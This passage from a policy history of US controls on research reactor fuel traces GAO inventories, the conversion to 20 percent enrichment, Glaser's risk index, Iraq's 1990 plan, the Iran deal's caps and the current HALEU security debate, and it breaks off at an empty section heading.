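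By 2011 the United States was comparing its nuclear material records every year with five partners, only one of which gave figures for each site. The annual report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the report for Euratom, which then had 27 member countries, was a single page. GAO asked DOE and the NRC for a current inventory by country and site, and neither could provide one.

DOE, the NRC and the State Department rejected GAO's proposal for annual reconciliations with every partner as impractical and unwarranted. They argued that IAEA safeguards already covered the material. DOE also warned that a reciprocal site-by-site exchange with Australia would cover a few Australian sites but hundreds of American ones, because so much Australian uranium was in the United States. GAO answered that the IAEA does not track material by its original supplier and keeps each country's figures confidential.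 Australia reconciled its accounts with all its partners and reported to its parliament every year on where its nuclear material was.

Despite their objections, the agencies did much of what GAO had asked. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), DOE completed a first inventory of American HEU abroad in June 2013 and found that more than 13,000 kilograms remained. In 2015 there was still no such inventory for separated plutonium. DOE's inventory suggests that most of the material the NRC could not verify in 1993 was still in foreign reactors and storage sites.

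GAO then compared the inventory with records of American security visits. It identified eleven important sites that no American team had visited for at least 20 years, which together held 2,261 kilograms of unirradiated and 1,327 kilograms of irradiated HEU. The amounts were known, but it was unclear whether the fences, guards and alarms were adequate. This mattered because sites had met international security guidelines on only 27 of 55 visits by American teams between 1994 and 2010. Results were better from 2009 to 2015, when 32 of 43 sites met the guidelines at the first visit.

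DOE accepted the recommendation to visit the eleven sites but considered the recommendation already implemented, because it was scheduling visits by priority and some governments had delayed or refused access. GAO disagreed because it was not clear that DOE had asked to visit all eleven sites.

### Whether any fuel reached a weapon

There is no documented case of a country diverting American-supplied research reactor fuel to a nuclear weapon. In 1982 DOE told GAO that it was "not aware of any diversion of HEU under IAEA safeguards", and GAO's later reports do not describe one either. But DOE was defending its own program, and the records were poor enough that it could have missed a small loss.

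The countries that did build weapons provide better evidence. Four recipients of American HEU later acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and each is known or believed to have had another source of material. India, which had received less than 50 grams of U-235 in HEU, used plutonium from its CIRUS reactor. Pakistan had received 5.2 kilograms and enriched its own uranium in centrifuges. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, is generally thought to have used plutonium from its French-supplied reactor. It has also long been suspected of obtaining American HEU, but from a fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, where uranium went missing in the 1960s, rather than from the fuel exported to Nahal Soreq.

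South Africa had received the most American fuel of the four. Its weapons used a simple design that needed about 55 kilograms of HEU each, so all the American fuel it ever received, even if none had been burned in a reactor, would have supplied little more than half of one weapon. This suggests why research fuel was not an attractive source, although a more skilled designer would have needed much less HEU.

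## 1978 to 2026: the return to 20 percent enrichment

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium, but it led American officials to re-examine all their nuclear exports, including the weapon-grade uranium fuel they were shipping to research reactors. Fear of terrorism was also growing, and a government's promise of peaceful use could not stop someone from stealing fresh fuel from a factory, a truck or a university storeroom.

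In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration said it would avoid new commitments to export significant amounts of HEU unless a project had exceptional merit and less enriched fuel was clearly infeasible. The president would have to personally approve any supply of more than 15 kilograms. The 15 kilograms was a threshold for review, so a country with a good case could still get more. In 1978 Congress also made exports conditional on "full-scope" safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a recipient's nuclear plants, not only the American-supplied ones.

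### The conversion program

Refusing to supply highly enriched uranium (HEU) would have shut down reactors that had no other fuel, so on March 1, 1978, the Department of Energy began the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program (RERTR), run by Argonne National Laboratory, to develop a substitute. That June, Dick Lewis of Argonne described the program to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed nuclear exports (*Briefing by Representatives of DOE/Argonne National Laboratory on Research Reactors*, 1978). He expected it to take five years and cost $10 million. The long-term goal was fuel below 20 percent enrichment, though he thought a few very powerful reactors would probably never be able to use it.

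Lewis was mainly concerned about fresh fuel in manufacture, transport and storage, before irradiation made it dangerous to handle. Dixon Hoyle of the State Department added that American officials had presented the program abroad largely as protection against terrorists, not as a sign that they distrusted anyone's intentions. General Atomic, an American fuel maker, had its own reason to cooperate, since it attributed about 40 percent of its manufacturing costs to accounting and physical security. It planned to stop making HEU fuel.

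Reactor operators were more cautious because they worried about performance and a reliable fuel supply. Some also feared that a new safety review would uncover other problems that could put them out of business. Lewis therefore set conditions that operators might accept: no significant loss of neutron flux at the same power, little extra cost, and no need to rebuild the reactor or raise its power.

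### How conversion works

A typical fuel plate has metal cladding on the outside and a layer called the fuel meat in the middle. The meat is a mixture of aluminum and either uranium or a uranium compound. If an operator put uranium enriched to 20 percent into the same plates and changed nothing else, the plates would hold nearly four-fifths less U-235. The reactor would run for a much shorter time on each load, if it started at all.

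The solution was to replace some of the aluminum with uranium. At 93 percent enrichment, 1.02 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter of fuel meat contains about 0.95 grams of U-235. At 19.75 percent, which manufacturers use to stay safely below the limit, the same amount of U-235 requires 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. The size of the plate and the width of the cooling channels don't change.

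Hafstad had proposed the same approach in 1954, but the manufacturers could not make it work then. By 1978 the best plates already held more than twice as much uranium by weight as the old alloy, but many reactors still used the alloy because it was cheap and reliable. Lewis estimated that many reactors of 5 to 50 megawatts could drop to 30 to 45 percent enrichment just by adopting the existing technology. Most of those below 10 megawatts could reach 20 percent by also using thicker fuel, and the rest needed new materials.

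He also acknowledged that anyone who developed a denser fuel for low enrichment could use it at 93 percent enrichment and get even better performance, so HEU would always have a technical advantage.

A converted reactor needs more U-235 than before because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, other elements in the new fuel may absorb more, and some operators raise the power to recover lost flux. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), it needs 1.2 to 2 times as much. Conversion therefore replaces each kilogram of HEU with 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (LEU).

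### The 1980 study

Participants in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a 66-country study that ended in 1980, recommended reducing enrichment "preferably to 20% or less", which they called "a fully adequate isotope barrier" to use in weapons. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quotes the passage in an article from about 2000, which also treats the study as the source of RERTR. But the American program began two years before the study ended.

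The study counted more than 150 HEU reactors of significant power in over 35 countries. It accepted 45 percent as an interim enrichment for some of them. Its criteria, much like Lewis's, allowed only a "marginal" loss of performance or increase in cost, but it did not define "marginal." Later estimates of what counted as marginal ranged from zero to more than 20 percent, and many operators who converted accepted a loss of about 15 percent.

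"Fully adequate" was a much stronger judgment than Hafstad's, which had depended on capping each country's stock. The passage on enrichment contained no such condition, and it completed the shift in official language that had begun by 1957.

### Why the mass limit did not return

If 20 percent enrichment is an adequate barrier for any amount of uranium, a mass limit is unnecessary. That is probably the main reason nobody revived the mass limit, though this is inferred from the officials' stated reasoning, not from a recorded decision.

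Concern about theft also favored lower enrichment over country limits. A country limit does little to protect a particular storeroom, since a thief needs only one store with enough material. Lower enrichment reduces the value of the fuel at every site, without requiring any government to accept a ceiling based on suspicion.

Conversion would also have been hard to reconcile with a strict mass limit. An operator who gave up HEU needed more U-235 and several times as much uranium, so a cap on either would have penalized the operators Washington was trying to persuade to convert. By the late 1970s many reactors were also far too powerful for a six-kilogram limit, since a 30-megawatt reactor burns around 11 kilograms a year.

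By Hafstad's standard, though, conversion alone is a fairly modest improvement. One kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent is 0.44 of his threshold, and the 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU that replace it are 0.18 to 0.30. If the formula is right and a skilled designer could use LEU directly in a weapon, conversion reduces the fuel's weapon potential by between a third and 60 percent.

### Glaser's calculation

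Glaser (2006) carried out the most careful public test of the 20 percent limit in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*. He asked which enrichment level minimizes the combined risk from the uranium in the fuel and the plutonium that forms in it.

He simulated a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 300 days a year and uses up 40 percent of the U-235 in its fuel. He kept the amount of U-235 per cubic centimeter the same at every enrichment level. For each level, he calculated how much fresh uranium the reactor needed in a year, how much uranium remained in the spent fuel, and how much plutonium had formed.

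To combine the amounts of uranium and plutonium in a single index, he divided each by its critical mass. He then reduced the uranium figure more at lower enrichments, because a chain reaction grows more slowly in dilute uranium. The index compares fuels and is not a count of weapons.

| Enrichment | Fresh uranium per year | Plutonium per year | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 463 kg | 3.02 kg | 0.76 |
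| 10% | 255 kg | 1.80 kg | 0.47 |
| 19.75% | 136 kg | 1.07 kg | 0.445 |
| 30% | 91 kg | 0.77 kg | 0.65 |
| 45% | 62 kg | 0.52 kg | 1.16 |
| 93% | 31 kg | 0.08 kg | 3.90 |

The index is lowest at 15 to 20 percent enrichment, and at 19.75 percent it is almost 90 percent below the value for weapon-grade fuel. Below about 15 percent, plutonium accounts for most of the risk. Glaser concluded that the limit was a sound and even optimal choice, and criticized designers who were again considering enrichments between 20 and 50 percent for new reactors.

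The case against high enrichment is much stronger than the case for 20 percent in particular. Going from 93 to 45 percent lowers the index by 2.74, while going from 10 to 19.75 percent lowers it by only 0.025. Because the index changes so little near its minimum, slightly different assumptions could move the best enrichment level to 12 percent or to 22.

The result also depends heavily on the usability factor. Counted in critical masses alone, a year's fresh fuel falls from 2.62 at 93 percent enrichment to 0.94 at 19.75 percent, a 64 percent reduction that is close to what Hafstad's formula gives. Multiplying by the usability factor of 0.16 lowers the second figure to 0.15. If a competent weapons program could overcome the slower chain reaction, LEU should score considerably worse.

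Glaser also considered a simpler weapon that can use only uranium. For that weapon, the index falls from 0.86 for weapon-grade fuel to 0.002 at 19.75 percent, so LEU is practically useless to a group with few technical resources. This supports the program's original argument about terrorists. LEU loses part of its advantage if a country can enrich uranium itself, even in a small pilot plant. At 640 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, the difference between LEU and HEU almost disappears. About 320 first-generation centrifuges could do that much work in a year.

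Glaser's plutonium estimate is also higher than Hafstad's from 1954. Hafstad expected a 30-megawatt reactor on 20 percent fuel to make about 0.6 grams of plutonium a day, whereas Glaser's model gives about 3.6 grams per operating day. Even so, the modeled reactor would take more than seven years to make 8 kilograms, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

The index measures the risk from one reactor's yearly fuel, so it cannot show how much fuel a country may safely hold. The model reactor needs 136 kilograms of LEU each year, more than four times Hafstad's ceiling for a whole country. A second reactor of the same kind would double the country's total without changing which enrichment is best.

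### Iraq's plan of 1990

Iraq is the clearest known case of a government planning to make a weapon from research reactor fuel. France had delivered roughly 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. The fuel survived and had been only lightly irradiated. By 1990 Iraq also had roughly 14 kilograms of fresh uranium enriched to 80 percent and some spent fuel, both from the Soviet Union. All of this material was under IAEA safeguards.

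In August 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, the Iraqi government ordered a crash program to produce one weapon by about April 1991. Glaser notes that Iraqi officials planned to enrich the 80 percent fuel further in a small cascade of 49 centrifuges. The bombing campaign that began in January 1991 ended the effort before Iraq had made a weapon. After the war, inspectors accounted for the fuel and had removed the last of it from Iraq by early 1994.

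The French fuel and the fresh Soviet fuel together contained about 22 kilograms of U-235, slightly less than one IAEA significant quantity but about ten times Hafstad's threshold. The Iraqi plan suggests that Hafstad's threshold was closer than the IAEA's to how a determined government would think, although Iraq never showed that the plan could work.

The American clause of 1955 would not have limited Iraq's stock, because it counted only American uranium. If France and the Soviet Union had each applied their own six-kilogram limit, Iraq could have held 12 kilograms of U-235, a little over half of what it had. At 93 and 80 percent enrichment, that would still have been more than five times the threshold. Such limits would have made the plan harder, especially after processing losses, but could not have ruled it out.

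In theory, a single limit on Iraq's whole stock, based on Hafstad's formula, would have prevented the plan. But it would have allowed only 2 to 3 kilograms of uranium at these enrichments, too little to run either reactor, so in practice it would have amounted to refusing to supply HEU.

Lower enrichment would have helped more. If the same 22 kilograms of U-235 had been in uranium enriched to 20 percent, Iraq would have had to do much more enrichment work to make weapon-grade material. By Glaser's figures, 49 centrifuges would have needed most of a year to produce less than half a significant quantity, and Iraq had only about eight months for the entire program. But a government with more time or more centrifuges could have used the LEU as a head start, which a limit on quantity would have reduced.

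### The export law

In 1992 Congress wrote the preference for low enrichment into law. Under section 2160d, the U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license HEU for a research reactor only if three conditions hold:

- No less enriched fuel or target can be used in that reactor. (A target is material that operators irradiate to make isotopes.)
- The recipient has promised to switch as soon as an alternative can be used.
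- The US government is actively developing an alternative for that reactor.

The third condition ties exports to fuel research. If Congress stopped paying for the research, a reactor that still depended on American HEU could lose its supply.

Under the law, an alternative fuel "can be used" only if RERTR has qualified it and it would allow the large majority of experiments without a large percentage increase in the cost of running the reactor. What counts as large is open to argument. Still, the United States exported no HEU in 1995 or 1996, so the law had a quick effect or at least reinforced a decline that was well under way.

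Section 2160d does not limit the amount of HEU in a license or in a country. The neighboring section 2160c, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires officials to ask the secretary of defense whether physical protection is adequate before an export or transfer of more than 5 kilograms of HEU. In 1994, Congress lowered this threshold from 20 kilograms. The secretary can describe a threat and recommend more security, but the section does not forbid the shipment.

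Five kilograms of uranium at 93 percent is about 2.2 times Hafstad's threshold, so a shipment large enough for a weapon by his standard could avoid the consultation. The rule also applies to each shipment separately, regardless of how much a country has already accumulated.

### Taking the fuel back

The United States did more to reduce existing stocks by taking back used fuel. Its previous return policy had lapsed for HEU in 1988 while officials worked on an environmental review, leaving operators unsure what to do with fuel they no longer needed. A new program began in May 1996 and covered American-origin LEU as well as HEU, because operators who converted to LEU would otherwise have lost the right to return their fuel. Eligible fuel originally had to be used up by May 2006, but the government later extended the deadline by ten years.

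Unlike the return clause in the 1955 agreements, the new program was voluntary, and it set no target for what a country could keep.

The IAEA supported similar work with fuel from other suppliers. These efforts have removed almost 3,500 kilograms of HEU from research reactor sites worldwide, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. That is a large amount by weapons standards, but the Department of Energy's 2013 inventory listed more than 13,000 kilograms of American HEU still abroad.

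### The exception for medical isotopes

Doctors use technetium-99m, which forms when molybdenum-99 decays, in most diagnostic procedures that involve radioactive tracers. Suppliers cannot stockpile either isotope, because both decay within hours or days. Four companies made at least 95 percent of the world's molybdenum-99 by irradiating HEU targets, and most of their HEU came from the United States, according to *Senate Report 111-120*.

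In 2005 Congress exempted these exports to certain countries from the 1992 conditions. The recipient had to use the HEU only to make isotopes, in a reactor that ran on LEU fuel or whose operator had agreed to convert it. The exemption protected patients from a shortage but weakened isotope producers' incentive to switch to LEU targets.

Congress reversed course with an act that took effect in January 2013. The act banned HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, provided that the government could certify a sufficient supply of isotopes made without HEU (Federal Register, 2020). In 2020 the government could not certify this, so the ban was delayed for two more years. The last export license for isotope production dates from April 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021). The secretaries of energy and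 health issued the certification in December 2021, and it took effect on January 2, 2022 (Department of Energy, 2021). Congress can still suspend the ban for up to 12 months in a critical shortage.

### The reactors that have not converted

By 1986 RERTR had qualified a uranium-silicon fuel with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimeter. The 1980 study had projected only about 3 grams in the long run, which it estimated would be enough for 90 percent or more of research reactors. Yet conversion was slow, partly for financial reasons.

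The article in Nuclear Engineering International gives the example of FRG-1, a 5-megawatt German reactor that converted in 1991. Conversion normally reduces a reactor's flux by about 15 percent. FRG-1 cost around $14 million a year to run, so its operator was in effect paying $2.1 million a year for nonproliferation, while competitors that kept HEU paid nothing. The calculation overstates the loss by assuming that every neutron is equally valuable, but an operator would still have had good reason to wait for others to convert first.

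The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 rule, *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*, required the reactors the commission licensed to convert to low-enriched uranium, partly as an example to foreign operators. The requirement applied only when the federal government paid and a suitable fuel existed, and it set no deadline. Of the 28 affected reactors, 16 would never need refueling, and the State Department saw little security benefit in converting them. The rule did not cover the Department of Energy's own reactors, which included some of the most powerful research reactors.

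For reactors like those, the obstacle is mainly technical. They achieve a flux of around a thousand trillion neutrons per square centimeter per second by producing a great deal of heat in a very small core. Thin fuel plates and narrow coolant channels carry the heat away, leaving no room for thicker fuel. A larger core would reduce the flux and put existing experiments in the wrong place. In 2016, seven American reactors and several in Europe and Russia could not convert with any fuel then available.

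According to the National Academies, particles of the uranium-silicon compound can fill only 50 to 55 percent of the meat before the plates become difficult to roll and more likely to fail. The main American alternative is a solid foil of uranium with 10 percent molybdenum, which needs no aluminum in the meat. Developers must show that the foil will neither swell enough to block the cooling channels nor leak radioactive material under the most severe conditions in each reactor.

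Conversion has taken much longer than Argonne expected. Argonne National Laboratory (2000) wrote that a new fuel would "soon" allow almost every research reactor to convert. Sixteen years later, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a National Academies review found 74 civilian reactors that still used HEU or planned to, eight of them in the United States.

Technical difficulty does not explain every reactor's use of highly enriched fuel. The German reactor FRM-II started up in 2004 on 93 percent fuel, a quarter of a century after RERTR began. Critics argued that a redesigned LEU core could have given its users the same neutron flux. Its operator was supposed to reduce enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010, but the denser fuel needed for this was still not available in 2016.

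Conversion has nevertheless made substantial progress. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors* counts 71 conversions in nearly 40 countries and another 31 reactors that have shut down permanently. The conversion of Nigeria's NIRR-1 in 2018 ended the use of HEU fuel in Africa's research reactors. The 2016 figure of 74 is therefore somewhat out of date, but it is still a better guide than the number of conversions because the remaining reactors include those that need the most fuel.

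The supply of LEU has also become a concern. The United States makes 19.75 percent fuel by diluting surplus weapons uranium, and in 2016 it had no plant that could enrich uranium to that level. Officials at the time expected the main surplus to be nearly used up by around 2025. They expected supplies to last until about 2033 if they also drew on a reserve intended for reactors that still needed HEU.

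The 1992 export conditions were still in force in early 2026, and American officials were still working on conversions abroad. In January 2026 they met engineers in Kazakhstan to plan the next steps in converting the IGR research reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026). The Kazakh team had made experimental fuel assemblies and full-scale graphite blocks containing LEU, but the reactor had not yet been converted.

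## 2015 to 2026: is a mass limit needed below 20 percent?

After 1978 American officials worked to bring research fuel below 20 percent enrichment, but they set no limit on how much of that fuel a country could hold. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on both enrichment and quantity in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power station fuel, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process.

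### Why the Iran deal had two caps

Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so Iran could hold about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that contains 7.4 kilograms of U-235. That is close to the six kilograms of 1955, but only by coincidence. Hafstad feared that a country might use its uranium as delivered, while the negotiators of 2015 worried that Iran would enrich its stock further in its own centrifuges.

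They wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. Analysts usually count one significant quantity, or 25 kilograms of contained U-235, as enough. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country has and on the uranium it starts with. About seven of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are U-235. Ignoring losses, enrichment to 3.67 percent removes about 800 of the other atoms and leaves 190 in total. At 20 percent, 35 atoms are left, and at 90 percent, eight. A country with a stock at 3.67 percent has already done much of the enrichment work, and one with a stock at 20 percent has done nearly all of it.

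Neither cap would have been enough alone. Under the enrichment cap alone, Iran could have built up many tons of uranium at 3.67 percent and then quickly enriched it further. The stock cap alone would have let it hold 300 kilograms of hexafluoride at 20 percent, which contains about 41 kilograms of U-235, or more than one and a half significant quantities. Under both caps, the whole stock contained less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium to make enough for a weapon.

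The deal also cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000. American officials estimated that these limits together lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Finished fuel from foreign suppliers did not count toward the 300 kilograms, so Iran's Russian-built power station could keep running. The pipeline allowance of 1955 had a similar purpose.

Iran had begun enriching uranium to almost 20 percent in 2010, saying that the Tehran research reactor was running out of fuel. The reactor had originally run on American weapon-grade fuel, but by then it used fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, the level that the RERTR program had promoted around the world. Iran's justification was plausible, but the enrichment left it with material much closer to weapon-grade than any power station needed. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could turn its existing 20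 percent uranium into fuel for the reactor, and any more fuel would come from abroad.

The IAEA found that Iran kept to both caps until mid-2019, so a limit on a country's stock of low-enriched uranium can work, at least when inspectors have much more access than the 1955 agreements gave them. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the caps a year later, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. A draft US–Iranian memorandum of June 2026 called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November, however, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

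### Power reactors that need tons of fuel

One small research reactor gave Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20 percent, and new power reactors could give other countries the same reason on a far larger scale. Today's power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, but many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between roughly 5 and just under 20 percent. The dispute concerns HALEU above 10 percent. The new reactor projects need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tons of HALEU, according to Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that has long criticized nuclear security.

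A thousand kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent is low-enriched uranium in law and in IAEA practice, but it contains 197.5 kilograms of U-235, about 32 times what Hafstad would have let a country hold.

The US government is paying to create this market. The Department of Energy is covering half the cost of two demonstration plants that would use tons of HALEU, including TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. It has also awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU production capacity, according to GAO. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which handles the department's nuclear weapons and nonproliferation work, supplies some of the fuel. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), from NNSA's nonproliferation office, describes diluting surplus weapons uranium into HALEU for industry.

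### The proposal for a limit of 10 to 12 percent

In June 2024 the journal Science published *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* by Scott Kemp, Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin (who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb) and Frank von Hippel. They concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used directly in a practical weapon, and that many of the proposed reactors would hold enough for one. Their main recommendations appear in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024).

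Kemp and his co-authors recommended that governments either restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment or guard fuel enriched beyond that as strictly as HEU and plutonium. They said the restriction would let many designs go ahead at modest cost. They also asked Congress to have NNSA commission a new review by experts from the weapons laboratories.

The two options address different dangers. Guards and alarms protect fuel from thieves, but they do little to stop a government from taking its own fuel, because the guards work for that government. Yet the most serious warning from Kemp and his co-authors was that if HALEU became a standard fuel, countries that had it would be "only days away from a bomb". That assumes a country had already secretly prepared the rest of the weapon. Of the two options, only the enrichment limit would do much about this danger. A limit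 on each country's stock would in principle help too, but it was not one of their main recommendations.

Industry already makes some fuel enriched above the usual 5 percent that a 10 percent limit would allow. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which is licensed to enrich up to 10 percent, first produced such fuel commercially in late 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026).

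### Objections to a lower limit

The American Nuclear Society replied in an open letter that it was "unconvinced" HALEU could lead to a surge in proliferation (Salem, 2024, *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story*). Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied in more detail in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They accepted that a HALEU weapon might be possible in theory, but argued that the Science paper had exaggerated how practical it was, partly by applying a simple formula to a kind of material it wasn't derived for.

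Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for many years. In 1984 he told Congress, at a hearing on converting research reactors, that an explosion was conceivable on paper with uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent. Cosgrove and Read point out that he added that "the penalties, however, are quite tremendous". He also supported considering 50 percent fuel for research reactors, when the proposal before Congress was for 20 percent. As far as Cosgrove and Read know, no weapons laboratory has ever tested a HALEU weapon. They concede that nobody can measure how hard it would be to build one without classified information.

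Kemp and his co-authors also compare HALEU with the plutonium in spent power reactor fuel. The United States has shown that such plutonium can explode, yet governments accept the risk because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fueled nuclear power. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a country needs a shielded plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, but not to process fresh HALEU. Once the plutonium is separated, international guidance puts 2 kilograms or more in the highest security category, which is roughly the treatment they want for HALEU.

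Cosgrove and Read are more persuasive on cost. The Science paper gave the economic consequences one sentence, and they traced its source to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which produce 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity. One analysis there found that microreactors had little economic reason to go much above 10 percent. That finding says nothing about the other designs:

- The smallest reactors lose many neutrons through the surface of the core and need higher enrichment to make up for it.
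- Some high-temperature reactors use tiny coated fuel particles that can withstand severe accidents. The larger versions should manage on less than 10 percent, but the smaller ones would not be viable.
- Fast reactors such as Natrium, which do not slow their neutrons down, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium.

A fast reactor could use plutonium instead, so a limit meant to reduce proliferation might encourage the use of a material that is easier to turn into a weapon. This is probably the best argument against a uniform limit of 10 or 12 percent, but it doesn't apply to the other option, stronger security, which Cosgrove and Read do not discuss. A fast reactor could keep its HALEU if the operator paid for the guards. Microreactor operators would probably find this hardest to afford, since a guard force costs about the same however little electricity the reactor sells.

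### What a significant quantity means

Just below 20 percent enrichment, the IAEA's significant quantity rises from 25 kilograms of contained U-235 to 75, which at 19.75 percent is about 380 kilograms of uranium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of fresh HEU within about a month, and the diversion of low-enriched uranium within a year. The larger quantity and longer time assume that a country would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon. If Kemp and his co-authors are right, a year is much too long.

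Lyman wrote about the history of these figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2025, using a newly declassified document nearly 50 years old. It was apparently an NRC paper about a State Department cable that proposed numerical goals for IAEA safeguards. The State Department sent the cable without the NRC's clearance, two days before talks in Europe began. American officials therefore settled their position on the numbers in a hurry, but the IAEA didn't necessarily just adopt them.

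In the article, Lyman described a significant quantity as "commonly understood" to be roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-like weapon. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, George Moore (2025) called the article excellent but objected to this description. He stressed that the IAEA's figure is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a weapon can't be ruled out, and is neither the amount a weapon requires nor the minimum. He noted that for plutonium the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms and the IAEA uses 8, because they make different assumptions about the adversary.

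The figure sets a goal for inspectors, who try to visit often enough that nobody can divert one significant quantity between visits. Moore estimated that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its members. Moore warned that if a country could make a weapon from less than a significant quantity, there was arguably a "hole" in the system.

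Moore's correction does not undermine Lyman's larger argument, and in one way it supports it. If the IAEA set the significant quantity partly to fit its inspection budget, the 75-kilogram figure does not prove that smaller amounts of HALEU are harmless. Nor is it evidence that 75 kilograms would make a weapon without further enrichment, because the IAEA did not choose the figure to answer that question.

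### A quantity that would trigger the highest security

Physical security rules sort nuclear material into three categories, with Category I the strictest. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more enters Category I at 5 kilograms of contained U-235. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent enters Category II at 10 kilograms of contained U-235 and stays there regardless of quantity. An operator with 20 tons of uranium at 19.75 percent is therefore in Category II, while one with 25 kilograms at 20 percent is in Category I.

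Lyman proposed closing this gap. Using public information and computer codes, he concluded that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of U-235 is about as attractive to a bomb-maker as Category I amounts of HEU, and that operators should protect it similarly. The table compares his figure with the others for uranium just below 20 percent.

| Standard | Contained U-235 | Uranium at about 20% | Consequence of reaching it |
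|---|---|---|---|
| Hafstad's ceiling, 1954 | 6.2 kg | 31 kg | The country may hold no more |
| Category II, current rules | 10 kg | about 50 kg | The operator must provide moderate security |
| Lyman's proposal, 2025 | about 20 kg | about 100 kg | The operator must provide the highest security |
| IAEA significant quantity | 75 kg | about 380 kg | Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of this size |

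Hafstad's formula gives some support to Lyman's figure of 20 kilograms. The formula requires about three times as much U-235 at 20 percent enrichment as at 93 percent, so 5 kilograms of weapon-grade material would correspond to about 15 kilograms at 20 percent. Lyman's figure is close to this but slightly more lenient.

His threshold would apply to an operator's holding, and an operator that reached it would need more guards but would not be refused more fuel. A country could have ten reactors, each with tons of HALEU, as long as it protected them all. Of the quantity limits since 1978, the Iran deal's cap is much closer to the 1955 clause.

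### American reviews and rules since 2025

Both sides wanted an official study. NNSA noted that the Science paper, the American Nuclear Society's letter and the authors' response to it all recommended that the agency evaluate the risk. On January 2, 2025, NNSA administrator Jill Hruby said she was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials post *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Hruby listed the quantity of fuel among the important factors, along with enrichment, fuel form and reactor type. She left office later that month with the change of administration, and it is unclear whether the study began.

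The NRC has gone further, although its proposal covers domestic security, not exports. In June 2026 it proposed new rules for Category II material in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The existing requirements date from 1979. After September 11, 2001, the commission ordered extra protection at fuel plants with Category I or III material. It didn't do so for Category II because only research reactors and similar facilities then held that much, and it dealt with those separately. HALEU would bring Category II material to many more sites.

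Under the proposal, operators would have to detect a theft promptly, delay anyone trying to steal material in bulk, and plan for their site's particular weaknesses. The commission could add or remove measures for an individual facility. These changes would strengthen Category II without moving HALEU into Category I. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked most of the wider rule but called this part a "bright spot". Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the rule recognizes that HALEU is more dangerous than previously assumed. The NRC described the changes more cautiously, as a way to fill a regulatory gap and help companies deploy reactors that use HALEU.

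The new theft provisions would also exempt fuel inside the protected areas of power plants licensed under the NRC's two older procedures. The commission reasons that the rules for power plants are already stricter. But it designed those rules mainly to prevent sabotage, and the same proposal would loosen them, for example by letting some operators rely on local police instead of their own armed guards. The public could comment until July 27, 2026.

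### Which side the 1954 memorandum supports

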